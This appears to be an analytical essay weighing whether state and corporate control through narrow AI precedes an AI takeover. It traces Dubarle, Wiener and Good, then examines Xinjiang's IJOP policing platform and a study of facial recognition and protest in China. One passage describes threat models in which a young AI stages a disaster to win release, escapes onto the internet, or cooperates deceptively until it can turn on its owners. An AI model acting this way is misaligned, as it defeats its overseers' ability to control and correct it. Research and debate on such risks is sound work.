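# Would State and Corporate Control Through Narrow AI Come Before a Takeover by General AI?

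## The claim, the rival claim and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Writers on the dangers of AI have mostly described one of two scenarios. In the first, a government or company uses AI to watch and steer the people under it until they can no longer resist. In the second, AI systems become more capable than people, stop following instructions and seize power for themselves.

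These fears raise the question of which would happen first. Some people hold that human control through AI will come well before any machine takeover, because fairly limited systems are enough to control a population. Others reply that far more general systems will arrive first, or soon enough to cut the period of human control short, and that one of them could take power suddenly if it escaped its makers' control. The answer affects which danger to guard against first. The dispute began before the field of AI got its name.

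### How general, and who holds the power

Narrow AI performs one task or a few related ones and cannot carry its skill over to unrelated work. A program that unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face cannot book a restaurant table. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of tasks but need not match people at all of them. For example, a chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord and then fix a spreadsheet. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how language programs moved from narrow to general. Developers used to train each program for a single job, such as translation. They now train one model on a vast body of text and have it do different jobs by describing each one in words.

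Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the online essay *Alignment is not all you need* uses a lower threshold, a system that can do what most remote workers can. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts one month and draft its contracts the next. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work, including engineering and politics, as chess programs already do at chess. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades.

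Other terms concern what people do with AI. Exploitation is when a government or firm uses AI to gain at the expense of the people subject to it, whether or not the gain lasts. A shop that uses AI to work out which customers never compare prices, and charges them more, is exploiting them even if they could leave tomorrow. Entrenchment is a gain in power that makes its holder harder to remove or constrain, as when a mayor uses street cameras to find out who organises the opposition and arrests them before the election. Lock-in is entrenchment that would last for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely. A harmless comparison is the order of the letters on a keyboard, which has outlived the typewriter because nobody has managed to change it.

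Three terms describe what AI systems might do themselves. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A system escapes when it acts outside the limits its developer set, on computers it had no authorisation to use. Neither amounts to an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals seize decisive power over humanity.

### The governing machine of 1948

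In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* ran an article on it by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian interested in logic, titled "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"). In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the article among the first reactions to the book in the general press, and notes that almost no real computers existed at the time, and none in France. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to government by computer, reprinted the French text in *Règne machinal* (2021).

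Dubarle began with machines that existed or that engineers were planning, among them a reading aid for the blind, a gun-director that predicts where an aeroplane will be, an automatic postal-cheque office and a chess player. All of them collect data, solve a set problem and, if necessary, carry out the solution. He then went much further, suggesting that a machine might collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and compute how events would most probably develop. A larger apparatus might cover all the political decisions of a state.

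He explained why this would bring power using John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of choice among players whose results depend on one another. If politics is a game with many players, the state that owns the machine becomes the shrewdest player in every field and the only one who coordinates all the others. Everyone else must then choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The state could force this choice just by playing the game, without any outside violence.

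Wiener later translated the passage a little loosely. Dubarle's machine takes into account the "mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", which Wiener rendered as quantities that it is possible to measure. The phrase more naturally means steps that a government can take, and Triclot also describes the machine's model as including the effects of policy. The slip matters because the machine in Wiener's translation resembles an opinion poll, whereas Dubarle's would let its owner try out interventions on a model of the population before choosing one, which is much closer to a tool of control.

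Dubarle did not expect it soon. The volume of information was one obstacle, but he thought a worse one was that predictions are unstable, since people change the rules of the game while they play it, partly in reaction to the results. He pointed to the Gallup polls, which had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He could see only two conditions that would make prediction stable. Either the mass of players is unaware enough for informed players to exploit it, or the players have enough goodwill to leave decisions to one or a few leaders. He added that informed players could bring about the unawareness themselves. This is already an argument about entrenchment, because a ruler whose machine works best on predictable people has a reason to make them predictable.

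By September 1950 Dubarle saw less urgency. Triclot reports that he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot also observes that Dubarle had missed the idea of a universal machine, a single device that can run any program, and had pictured something more like a giant punched-card office. In present terms, that is narrow AI on an enormous scale.

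Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle over several pages but rejected any reading of the passage as a prediction of rule by machines. (Quotations are from the revised 1954 edition.) He thought the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to gain autonomous control over humanity. The real danger, he wrote, was that a person or group would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to gain more control over everyone else. He also warned that leaders might, without any machine, govern by techniques so narrow and indifferent to human possibility that a machine could have conceived them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this, with game theory as the technique and groups of planners as the machinery.

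This is the precursor of the claim that human control comes first. But Wiener thought machines did not dominate people because they could not yet take into account how varied human situations are, and he wrote that this weakness "saves us so far". A few pages earlier, he had used chess machines that learn to show how control might fail. If the designer does not build in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, the machine may turn without notice into one that does a totally different task. Wiener's argument against machine takeover therefore applied only to the machines of his day.

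### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The rival claim is about as old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control".

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, an early version of which appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He thought science would then develop explosively, and guessed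 that this would happen in 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) appeared three years later and is the version that people still cite. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by Burden and colleagues).

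Good wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on its early construction, though later writers often treat the passage as a warning. His argument also doesn't fully explain how a takeover would happen. It concerns the design of machines, and it leaves open how long each round of design takes and how a machine skilled at design would gain control of armies or power stations. Later models of growth try to address the question of timing.

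Good also considered politics in his 1962 essay. His machines would make political and economic suggestions, and he eventually wanted only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that machine intelligence would hit a ceiling. People would then have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and similar work, which would still transform research and trade. That would be the world of Dubarle's governing machine, in which the state's tools keep improving but no superior intelligence appears.

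### Different catastrophes at different stages

Wiener and Good need not contradict each other if they were talking about different periods. Turchin and Denkenberger take roughly this approach in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, which they assume will increase over time, and by who causes the harm: someone who makes a mistake, someone who intends harm, an owner who takes risks for profit, the AI itself, several parties at once, or nobody in particular.

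At the narrow stage, AI depends on people, so people cause many of the disasters. They might release computer viruses with some intelligence, or swarms of armed drones. A worldwide surveillance system might produce what Turchin and Denkenberger call "computer totalitarianism". They also think that narrow AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In one route they describe, a nuclear superpower's secret service adds AI to the money, forces and information it already has.

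Young AI is slightly better than people and can improve itself, but its owners can still switch it off and competitors may catch up, so it has to act quickly. The dangers at this stage come from its efforts to survive. It might stage a disaster so that its operators release it, or escape onto the internet and hide there while it gathers resources. Mature AI has already overcome its owners and competitors, and the danger then depends on its goals. The standard example is a machine that turns everything into paperclips because somebody gave it the goal of making them.

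The scheme accommodates both sides by placing human misuse early and machine takeover late. It does not settle the dispute, because it orders the stages without dating them, and the narrow stage could last five years or fifty. Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance by 2061, though about a tenth of them expected it as early as 2023. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. They still list a worldwide dictatorship, but they expect such a society to be fragile and liable to collapse, so their work does not support the claim that AI would make tyranny last.

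Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use a wider standard that also counts a permanent dystopia. They propose that existing AI can make such an outcome more likely without AGI, partly by shifting power between states, companies and citizens. They cite the spread of face recognition and predictive policing as an example of the shift between states and citizens. Their example for companies and states is Facebook, which in 2021 restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would make platforms pay for news. Facebook's leverage over the government came from its audience at least as much as from its AI. The paper is a position paper, and they call its main idea a hypothesis.

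### The last systems before AGI

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, posted on an online forum in 2022 by a user called yieldthought, is the bluntest statement of the claim that control through narrow AI would come first. "Alignment" is the task of getting an AI system to act on the values its makers intend. The post responded to the Future Fund, a charitable funder, which had estimated that if somebody developed AGI by 2070, there would be a 15% chance of humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential through loss of control of AGI.

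yieldthought's reasoning goes like this. Progress towards AGI comes in steps, and each new system soon passes from a research group to everyone else. Before AGI there will be "AGI-1" (read: AGI minus one), very capable but not quite superhuman. Unless takeoff is explosive, somebody will use AGI-1 for deliberate harm. Harm of that kind also needs less capability than harm through misalignment, which becomes a serious problem only once a system's solutions are hard for people to check. So the Future Fund's 15% must assume that humanity has already survived the misuse of AGI-1, and the true figure is smaller:

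P(catastrophe from misalignment) = P(humanity survives misuse of AGI-1) × 15%

In a reply to a commenter, yieldthought put the result at "well below 5%", after also allowing for the chances that work against misuse makes alignment easier or that the trouble slows research. For the result to be that low, these effects would together have to remove more than two thirds of the original risk. The post gives no estimate for any of them.

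Commenters raised two good objections. One wrote that misuse would spare humanity the later problem only if it were itself on the scale of an existential catastrophe, and he was not convinced it would be. This weakens the formula but doesn't affect the question of order, because a government can exploit its people and entrench itself without ending civilisation. Another commenter thought the two failures would come extremely close together, so preventing the first would gain little time. That objection does affect the question of order, because if the last systems before AGI precede it by only a few months, nobody has long to use them to build a lasting regime.

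The post also doesn't fully match the claim about governments and firms, because most of yieldthought's culprits are individuals and small groups: a jilted lover, terrorists, pranksters, a party manipulating an election. Misuse of that sort may do great harm without entrenching anyone in power.

### The premises

The claim that state and corporate control through narrow AI will come first needs four things to be true.

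1. Tools adequate for controlling a population exist before AGI does.
2. The governments and firms that hold these tools use them for control.
3. The control becomes hard to reverse.
4. The interval before AGI is long enough for all this to happen.

Dubarle argued for the first and third premises, though by 1950 he had doubts about how soon the first would hold. Wiener's reply is mostly about the second. The premises need different kinds of evidence, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. A working camera network is evidence for the first premise, but the second needs evidence that a government uses the network against its critics. Even then, the third remains open, because voters, courts or a rival faction may still undo what the government has done.

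The rival claim needs two.

1. General AI arrives before entrenchment is complete.
2. An escaped system could take power quickly.

Let *s* be the year in which adequate tools exist, *e* the number of years their holders need to turn them into entrenched power, and *g* the year in which AGI arrives. The claim requires *s* + *e* < *g*, and the first premise of the rival claim is the reverse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about *e*. Nobody has a good figure for it, and it surely differs between a one-party state that already owns the cameras and a democracy that has to buy them. The rival claim also involves *k*, the number of years from the arrival of AGI to a takeover, because a takeover interrupts entrenchment only if *g* + *k* < *s* + *e*. If *k* is large, AGI could arrive early and governments could still finish entrenching their power, now with better tools.

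The two sides can agree on some points. Exploitation can be widespread for years without ever leading to entrenchment. If so, someone who expects a sudden takeover can accept the first two premises of the claim without weakening their own position.

### Four outcomes

Leaving aside the happy case in which neither danger comes about, the premises allow four outcomes.

In the first sequence, exploitation comes before takeover. Governments and firms use narrow systems against the people under them, with or without lasting success, and a general system later takes power from both them and the people they rule. Turchin and Denkenberger's stages follow this order if read as a forecast.

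The "exploitation only" outcome follows if machine intelligence reaches the limit that Good thought unlikely, or if AGI arrives and stays under somebody's control. The people at the bottom may not gain much from AGI staying under control, since much depends on who controls it.

The third outcome, which is the pure form of the rival claim, is a takeover with hardly any exploitation before it. AGI arrives while the tools of control are still patchy or still held by governments that voters can remove, and *k* is short.

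Last, both may come through the same general systems. A government might skip the narrow tools, or outgrow them, and give the work of surveillance and administration to a general-purpose model or to AGI. A small group might go further and seize the state using AI in place of soldiers and officials, which is called an AI-enabled coup. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage over one that runs away early, because it doesn't need to hide from them or fight them. It could cooperate until it was superintelligent and had a large infrastructure, and only then turn on them. On that path, the ruler's power and the system's power would grow together for years, and outsiders might be unable to tell which of the two was becoming entrenched.

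## Xinjiang's policing platform

The fullest known use of limited software to control a population is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In 2014 the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign there against what it calls terrorism. From about 2016 officials sent people to camps for political indoctrination without trial, holding up to a million by some estimates. To help choose whom to detain, the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), software that gathers and compares records on residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

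Outsiders know how the platform works mainly from a phone app and a leak. Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, obtained a copy of the police app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports what they found. Later that year, ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published secret Chinese government papers that had been leaked to it, calling them the China Cables. They include four bulletins on the platform from June 2017 and a manual for running the camps. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, judged them genuine. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

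### From a phone call to a camp

Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked spreadsheet listing more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had apparently flagged. The entry for a woman from Aksu prefecture, whom the group calls Ms T, records four phone calls with a foreign number in March 2017 and gives their length to the second. The group's researchers called the number and reached her sister.

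The calls were a small part of what the platform could hold on a resident. It also took in data from cameras, checkpoints that read ID cards, and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), the group's first report on the platform, also lists records the authorities already had, such as those on health, banking and family planning. Officials collected the rest in person. The app's forms ask for a person's height, blood type and car colour, and ask which of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, the person uses. One businessman had to fill in a form that asked how many times a day he prayed.

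The platform links these records by national identity number. Since July 2016, for example, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an ID card to buy petrol, while equipment at the entrance reads the number plate. The platform checks whether the buyer is the car's registered owner, which only requires matching two tables on a shared column, and alerts an officer if it is somebody else.

The bulletins contain lists that simple queries could produce. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had used one ID card to open and close an account three or more times.

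The platform could issue an alert if, for example, a phone went "off-grid", a household used an unusual amount of electricity, or a traveller stayed abroad "too long". Some alerts concerned only a person's relations, so an officer might have to question a man because his cousin had a new phone number. The platform flagged Ms T for links to a country that the authorities considered sensitive.

The alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and a form to fill in. Human Rights Watch found that the form for high electricity use has a menu of explanations: the household has bought new appliances, is renovating, farms, owns tools with no reasonable domestic use, or has no explanation. The officer then marks whether the police should investigate further. The code contains three possible instructions for people whom the platform recognises at a checkpoint: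 collect information, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Officials were supposed to follow up names on the same day and weigh them with other information, such as behaviour at political study meetings. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in the decision to detain. Around the time they detained Ms T, the police questioned her about her sister. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends. The sister believes the work is forced, because Ms T had been training for a different occupation.

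### One week in June 2017

The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers the week from 19 to 25 June in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508. By the end of the week, about two thirds of the people flagged had been sent to the camps or criminally detained.

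| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Share sent to camps | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | 0 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 |
| Total in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% | 706 |

The figures aren't perfectly consistent. The prefectures' flags add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the four outcomes account for only 23,993 people. ICIJ also describes the 706 as formally arrested, although in Chinese procedure criminal detention comes before formal arrest.

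The differences between prefectures are much larger than these errors. A flagged person in Hotan was more than twice as likely to go to a camp as one in Kizilsu, and Kashgar, with two thirds of the names, reported no criminal detentions. The platform may have flagged different sorts of people in each place. But the same bulletin tells prefectures to choose a measure for each person by weighing the platform's tags, which left local officials considerable discretion. In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, told them to intensify their checks.

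The platform reached this scale within fifteen months of March 2016, when China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military contractor that built it, announced the contract. This is rare evidence about *e*, the years between adequate tools and entrenched power, but it covers only the time needed to put the tools to use. The Communist Party had ruled since 1949 and already controlled the police and the courts, so the case cannot show how long a government with organised rivals would need.

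### Fixed rules and human work

The face recognition on some cameras clearly used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The app could also check whether a face matched the photograph on an ID card. The flagging looks much cruder. According to Human Rights Watch, much of the system appears to consist of simple conditional statements, such as a rule to investigate any driver who isn't the car's registered owner.

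Mulvenon described the platform to ICIJ in far grander terms, as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. Human Rights Watch's account deserves more weight because it rests on the app's code, but its researchers had no password and never reached the central computers, so they could not tell how far those used more advanced methods. Nobody outside has measured what share of the flags came from machine learning. The visible evidence suggests that joined databases and fixed rules were enough for much of the work, and therefore that the claim's first premise, that tools adequate for control exist before AGI, requires even less AI than its defenders usually assume.

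The system also needs a very large number of people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state firms to visit and watch residents, and they hired thousands of new security personnel. The platform used the information these officials entered, along with police reports. Informants also watched people, and guards ran the camps. *China Cables Telegram* (2019), the camp manual, requires cameras to cover dormitories and classrooms without blind spots. It also requires dormitory doors to be double-locked and detainees to stay for at least a year, although some former detainees report getting out sooner.

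At first, the camps did not depend on the platform. The detention dates on the Aksu list begin in mid-2016, when the police were about to start buying parts of the system. Human Rights Watch compares the controls on movement to those under Mao Zedong, when the police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered to live. The government had let most of those controls lapse after 1979 because the economy needed workers to move. With the platform, it could stop selected people at checkpoints and let the rest go to work, which would have been very hard with paper files.

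### Cheaper watching, earlier intervention and self-censorship

The platform most clearly saves labour in surveillance. Checking one more driver at a petrol pump used to take an officer's time and now takes almost none. But every alert then needed a visit and a form, so easier detection left officials with far more to follow up. One official complained that colleagues had worked until "their eyes are so tired and reddened".

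Surveillance may also let the police act earlier. A police researcher on a similar project in Kashgar prefecture gave the example of a person who usually buys 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly buys 15. Officers would then visit to check how it was being used. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found a similar aim in a town in Shanghai, which sought software in a 2023 purchasing document to detect crowds gathering and raise an alarm. Their account of the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns is weaker evidence that the police can predict unrest. The authorities traced protesters who had covered their faces, visited them at home and warned them never to protest again. The police had not stopped the protests, but they were good at identifying people afterwards, which might prevent the next one.

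The third effect is that people who know they are watched begin to police themselves. Many of the former residents interviewed by Human Rights Watch had stopped saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. A man called Alim, who had been released from a detention centre, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and the police told him to avoid public places. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks and turned down invitations to internet cafés. He had become more predictable, which is what Dubarle thought a governing machine would need from its subjects. The interviewees were people who had left Xinjiang and agreed to talk, so their accounts are evidence that self-censorship happened but not of how common it was. Measuring how much surveillance reduces protest would require statistics.

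### False alarms and quotas

A critic could reply that a system like this produces mostly false alarms, even if everyone involved is honest, because the events it tries to predict are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and that the platform caught 99% of those 1,300 people while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,290 plotters and 130,000 innocent people, so about one flag in a hundred would be correct. These rates are invented, and they favor the software.

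Officials made the platform's output worse. One of them told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or took part in riots. Then every area received a quota, and "we began to arrest people randomly". They took drunkards, people who argued in the neighbourhood and people they thought lazy, and accused them all of extremism. This account comes from one anonymous official, but the Aksu list fits it. The list includes a man who had failed to pay rent on his land. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and they did not accuse any of those people of violence. About four in five of those people were detained because they were related to somebody else under suspicion.

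The same official said that when the platform lost track of a villager, officers would go to his house and ask whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. They could never have finished their tasks if they had taken each one seriously. The app was supposed to prevent this by logging officers' locations and scoring their performance, but a completed form scored well whether or not it was true.

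Bad data could become a reason for suspicion. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee acknowledged that some names on the June list belonged to dead people whose documents others were using, and that some people had moved. But it called cases that were hard to check "risks within risks" and required officials to pursue them harder. Ryan and colleagues add that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, while the police had orders to follow the platform without question.

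The platform, then, was probably poor at finding terrorists. The Chinese government said in response to the China Cables that Xinjiang had had no terrorist incidents in three years, but the camps and checkpoints were operating in the same period, so this is weak evidence that the software was accurate. Its errors may have mattered much less for subduing the population. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that part of the fear comes from not knowing "when you're not OK". Arbitrary arrests can produce that fear at least as well as accurate ones.

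The critic is right about prediction but mostly wrong about control. The exception is when a government wants to find the few people who are actually organising against it, because that requires accurate records, and quotas and invented answers make records less accurate.

### Language models since 2023

The app, the four bulletins and the Aksu list date from 2017 and 2018, so they describe the platform as it was then. By 2020 officials were also using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose people for work in distant factories. Human Rights Watch also found a purchasing document for a second system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. Ryan and colleagues treat Xinjiang's older surveillance as well documented and concentrate on what the authorities have added since 2023, much of which is general-purpose AI.

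In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had connected DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model, to the "city brain" that pools the city's data. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu, reported that its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses are still at a fairly early stage, and that AI has so far worsened existing threats in Chinese criminal justice without creating new ones. Their evidence on these uses comes from the bureaus' own statements, and police forces have reasons to exaggerate how modern they are.

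A system for prosecutors in Shanghai is more interesting than most of the police announcements because it puts pressure on officials who disagree with it. A prosecutor who intends to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and complete an approval form. Agreeing with the model therefore saves paperwork, whereas officials in Xinjiang could ignore an alert by filling in a form carelessly.

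Censorship is more automated. Software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance scans posts, pictures and video and deletes forbidden material within seconds. The companies also sell these tools to smaller firms, which must by law censor their own users. Yet Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for human censors and found that employers still wanted people with "political acumen", because software handles satire, coded speech and sudden changes in the official line badly. Most of the jobs are junior posts that pay 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly US$420 to US$840), and part of the work is correcting the software's mistakes so that it improves.

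The chatbots are censored too. A national standard requires their makers to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, including political ones. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports research that seems to show tighter controls on newer models, and argues that censorship is moving from deleting what people write to shaping how they think. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, an interview published by Global Issues in March 2026, Ryan described a many-layered system designed to expand state control.

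Commercial models, including DeepSeek, handle Uyghur poorly because it has too few speakers to be worth much to the companies. The state is therefore paying to develop its own. A laboratory set up by the education ministry in Beijing in 2023 is building language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and it intends to use them in a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion.

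If these models work, they could take over some of the reading and form-filling that wore out officials in Xinjiang. That exhaustion gave a little protection to the villager whose visitors wrote down that he had been in the fields. Ryan and colleagues expect the remaining need for human censors to shrink as the technology improves. How fully AI could replace officials matters even more to someone trying to seize a state than to a government that already has plenty of them.

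## Whether facial recognition keeps governments in power

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much facial recognition reduces protest across China. They asked whether local governments buy it after unrest and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. They also followed the companies that won the contracts, because government spending may lead them to develop better tools of control.

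### Contracts and protests

The record of unrest comes from GDELT, a project whose software scans news articles from around the world and logs the events they describe. It contains 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020, a mixture of protests, demands and threats. The average prefecture, an administrative unit below the province, had 2.4 events a quarter. Some had far more, so the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was 18.5.

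To measure purchases, they used a Ministry of Finance database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In it they found 28,023 contracts between the police or other public-security bodies and the 7,837 Chinese firms they had identified as makers of facial-recognition AI. In one signed in 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang asked for a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

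The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial and central governments. In Xinjiang, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the public-security AI contracts, so the study mostly describes ordinary Chinese policing.

Places with a lot of protest buy a lot of surveillance, so comparing prefectures directly might wrongly suggest that cameras cause protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. Local changes could still affect both unrest and purchases. For example, a local boom could bring both new money for the police and new grievances. The researchers used the weather to address this problem.

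### Why thunder helps

The researchers needed something that changes the amount of protest without otherwise changing what the police buy. Weather might do this, since people are less likely to march in a thunderstorm. But weather makes no difference on days when nobody planned to march, so they combined local weather with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. They started with 18 daily measures, such as rainfall and visibility, and used a statistical method called LASSO to discard the combinations that predicted little. LASSO gave the most weight to thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

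Suppose protests are spreading across the country and a storm hits one city but misses another where people are just as angry. Much of the difference in unrest between the two cities is then due to chance. If the city with more unrest buys more facial recognition in the next quarter, the unrest is probably the reason.

This method assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. But a bad storm might also damage the local economy and leave the police with less to spend. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income and government revenue, their results barely changed.

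### What unrest does to purchases, and purchases to unrest

A rise of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events) was followed in the next quarter by a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases of public-security AI (roughly 0.7 of a contract). The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, as one would expect if officials were reacting to events.

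The estimates using weather were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38, but they need some caution because they depend on how the method randomly divides the data. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. In Xinjiang, by contrast, surveillance and police hiring grew together.

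Whether the purchases then reduce unrest is harder to establish, because the places that buy are the places already in trouble. So Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours protest produces less of it where the police already own the technology. Leaving out the controls, they estimated:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is how much AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. If facial recognition dampens protest, *c* should be negative. In the basic version, *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23, so unrest responded about a quarter less to protest weather in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average. With AI and cameras measured together, the paper reports a reduction of half, though the coefficients imply slightly more, around 60%. Cameras without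 the AI had no detectable effect.

AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on protests. This counts against the alternative explanation that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

The result has two weaknesses. The basic estimate of *c* is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, although it meets a stricter one when the comparison accounts for population. And *a* is almost zero, at −0.008, so in average weather a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had about one event fewer every seven quarters. Prefectures whose police had large stocks of both AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because the most troubled places buy the most. The study found a smaller surge in unrest when conditions favour protest, which is useful to a government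 but much less than general calm.

### What the contracts do for the suppliers

After a firm won its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of roughly half. About five of those were for commercial customers. Police contracts give firms money and may also give them access to large government datasets, which they can use to develop products for shops or banks.

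To check whether any government contract would have had the same effect, Beraja and colleagues compared firms with security contracts to firms whose first contract in an equally restless prefecture came from another public body. The firms with security contracts produced between four and ten more products, depending on the method, though the lowest of the ordinary estimates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting.

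The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which unrest leads the government to buy AI, the purchases weaken protest, and the money helps firms build better AI that strengthens the government further. The study has evidence for most of the loop, but the last step, in which the new products reduce protest further, is an inference. Many of these products were probably modest, since Beraja and colleagues call them "micro-inventions".

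### Fewer protests and longer rule

Beraja and colleagues explicitly decline to say that China's stability comes mainly from AI, and their data couldn't show that facial recognition keeps the Communist Party in power. The party governed every prefecture in the sample in every quarter, so the data include no case of it losing power. Similarly, a trial in which a drug lowers blood pressure but nobody has a heart attack can't show whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

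Not every protest threatens the regime. Some of the events were demands for material aid. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that reports of local unrest help Beijing because they reveal problems local officials would rather hide. If so, police who become very good at preventing local protest could leave the central government less informed.

Protest can also be delayed. The demonstrations against China's Covid lockdowns in November 2022 came almost two years after the sample ends, and the country's police had been buying these systems for years. The government greatly relaxed its restrictions on 7 December. The party gave way on the policy and stayed in power, and counts of local events up to 2020 gave no reason to expect either outcome.

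The study is therefore good evidence that adequate tools exist before AGI and that a government buys them to control people. It is much weaker evidence about whether that control is hard to reverse.

### How the worst regimes ended

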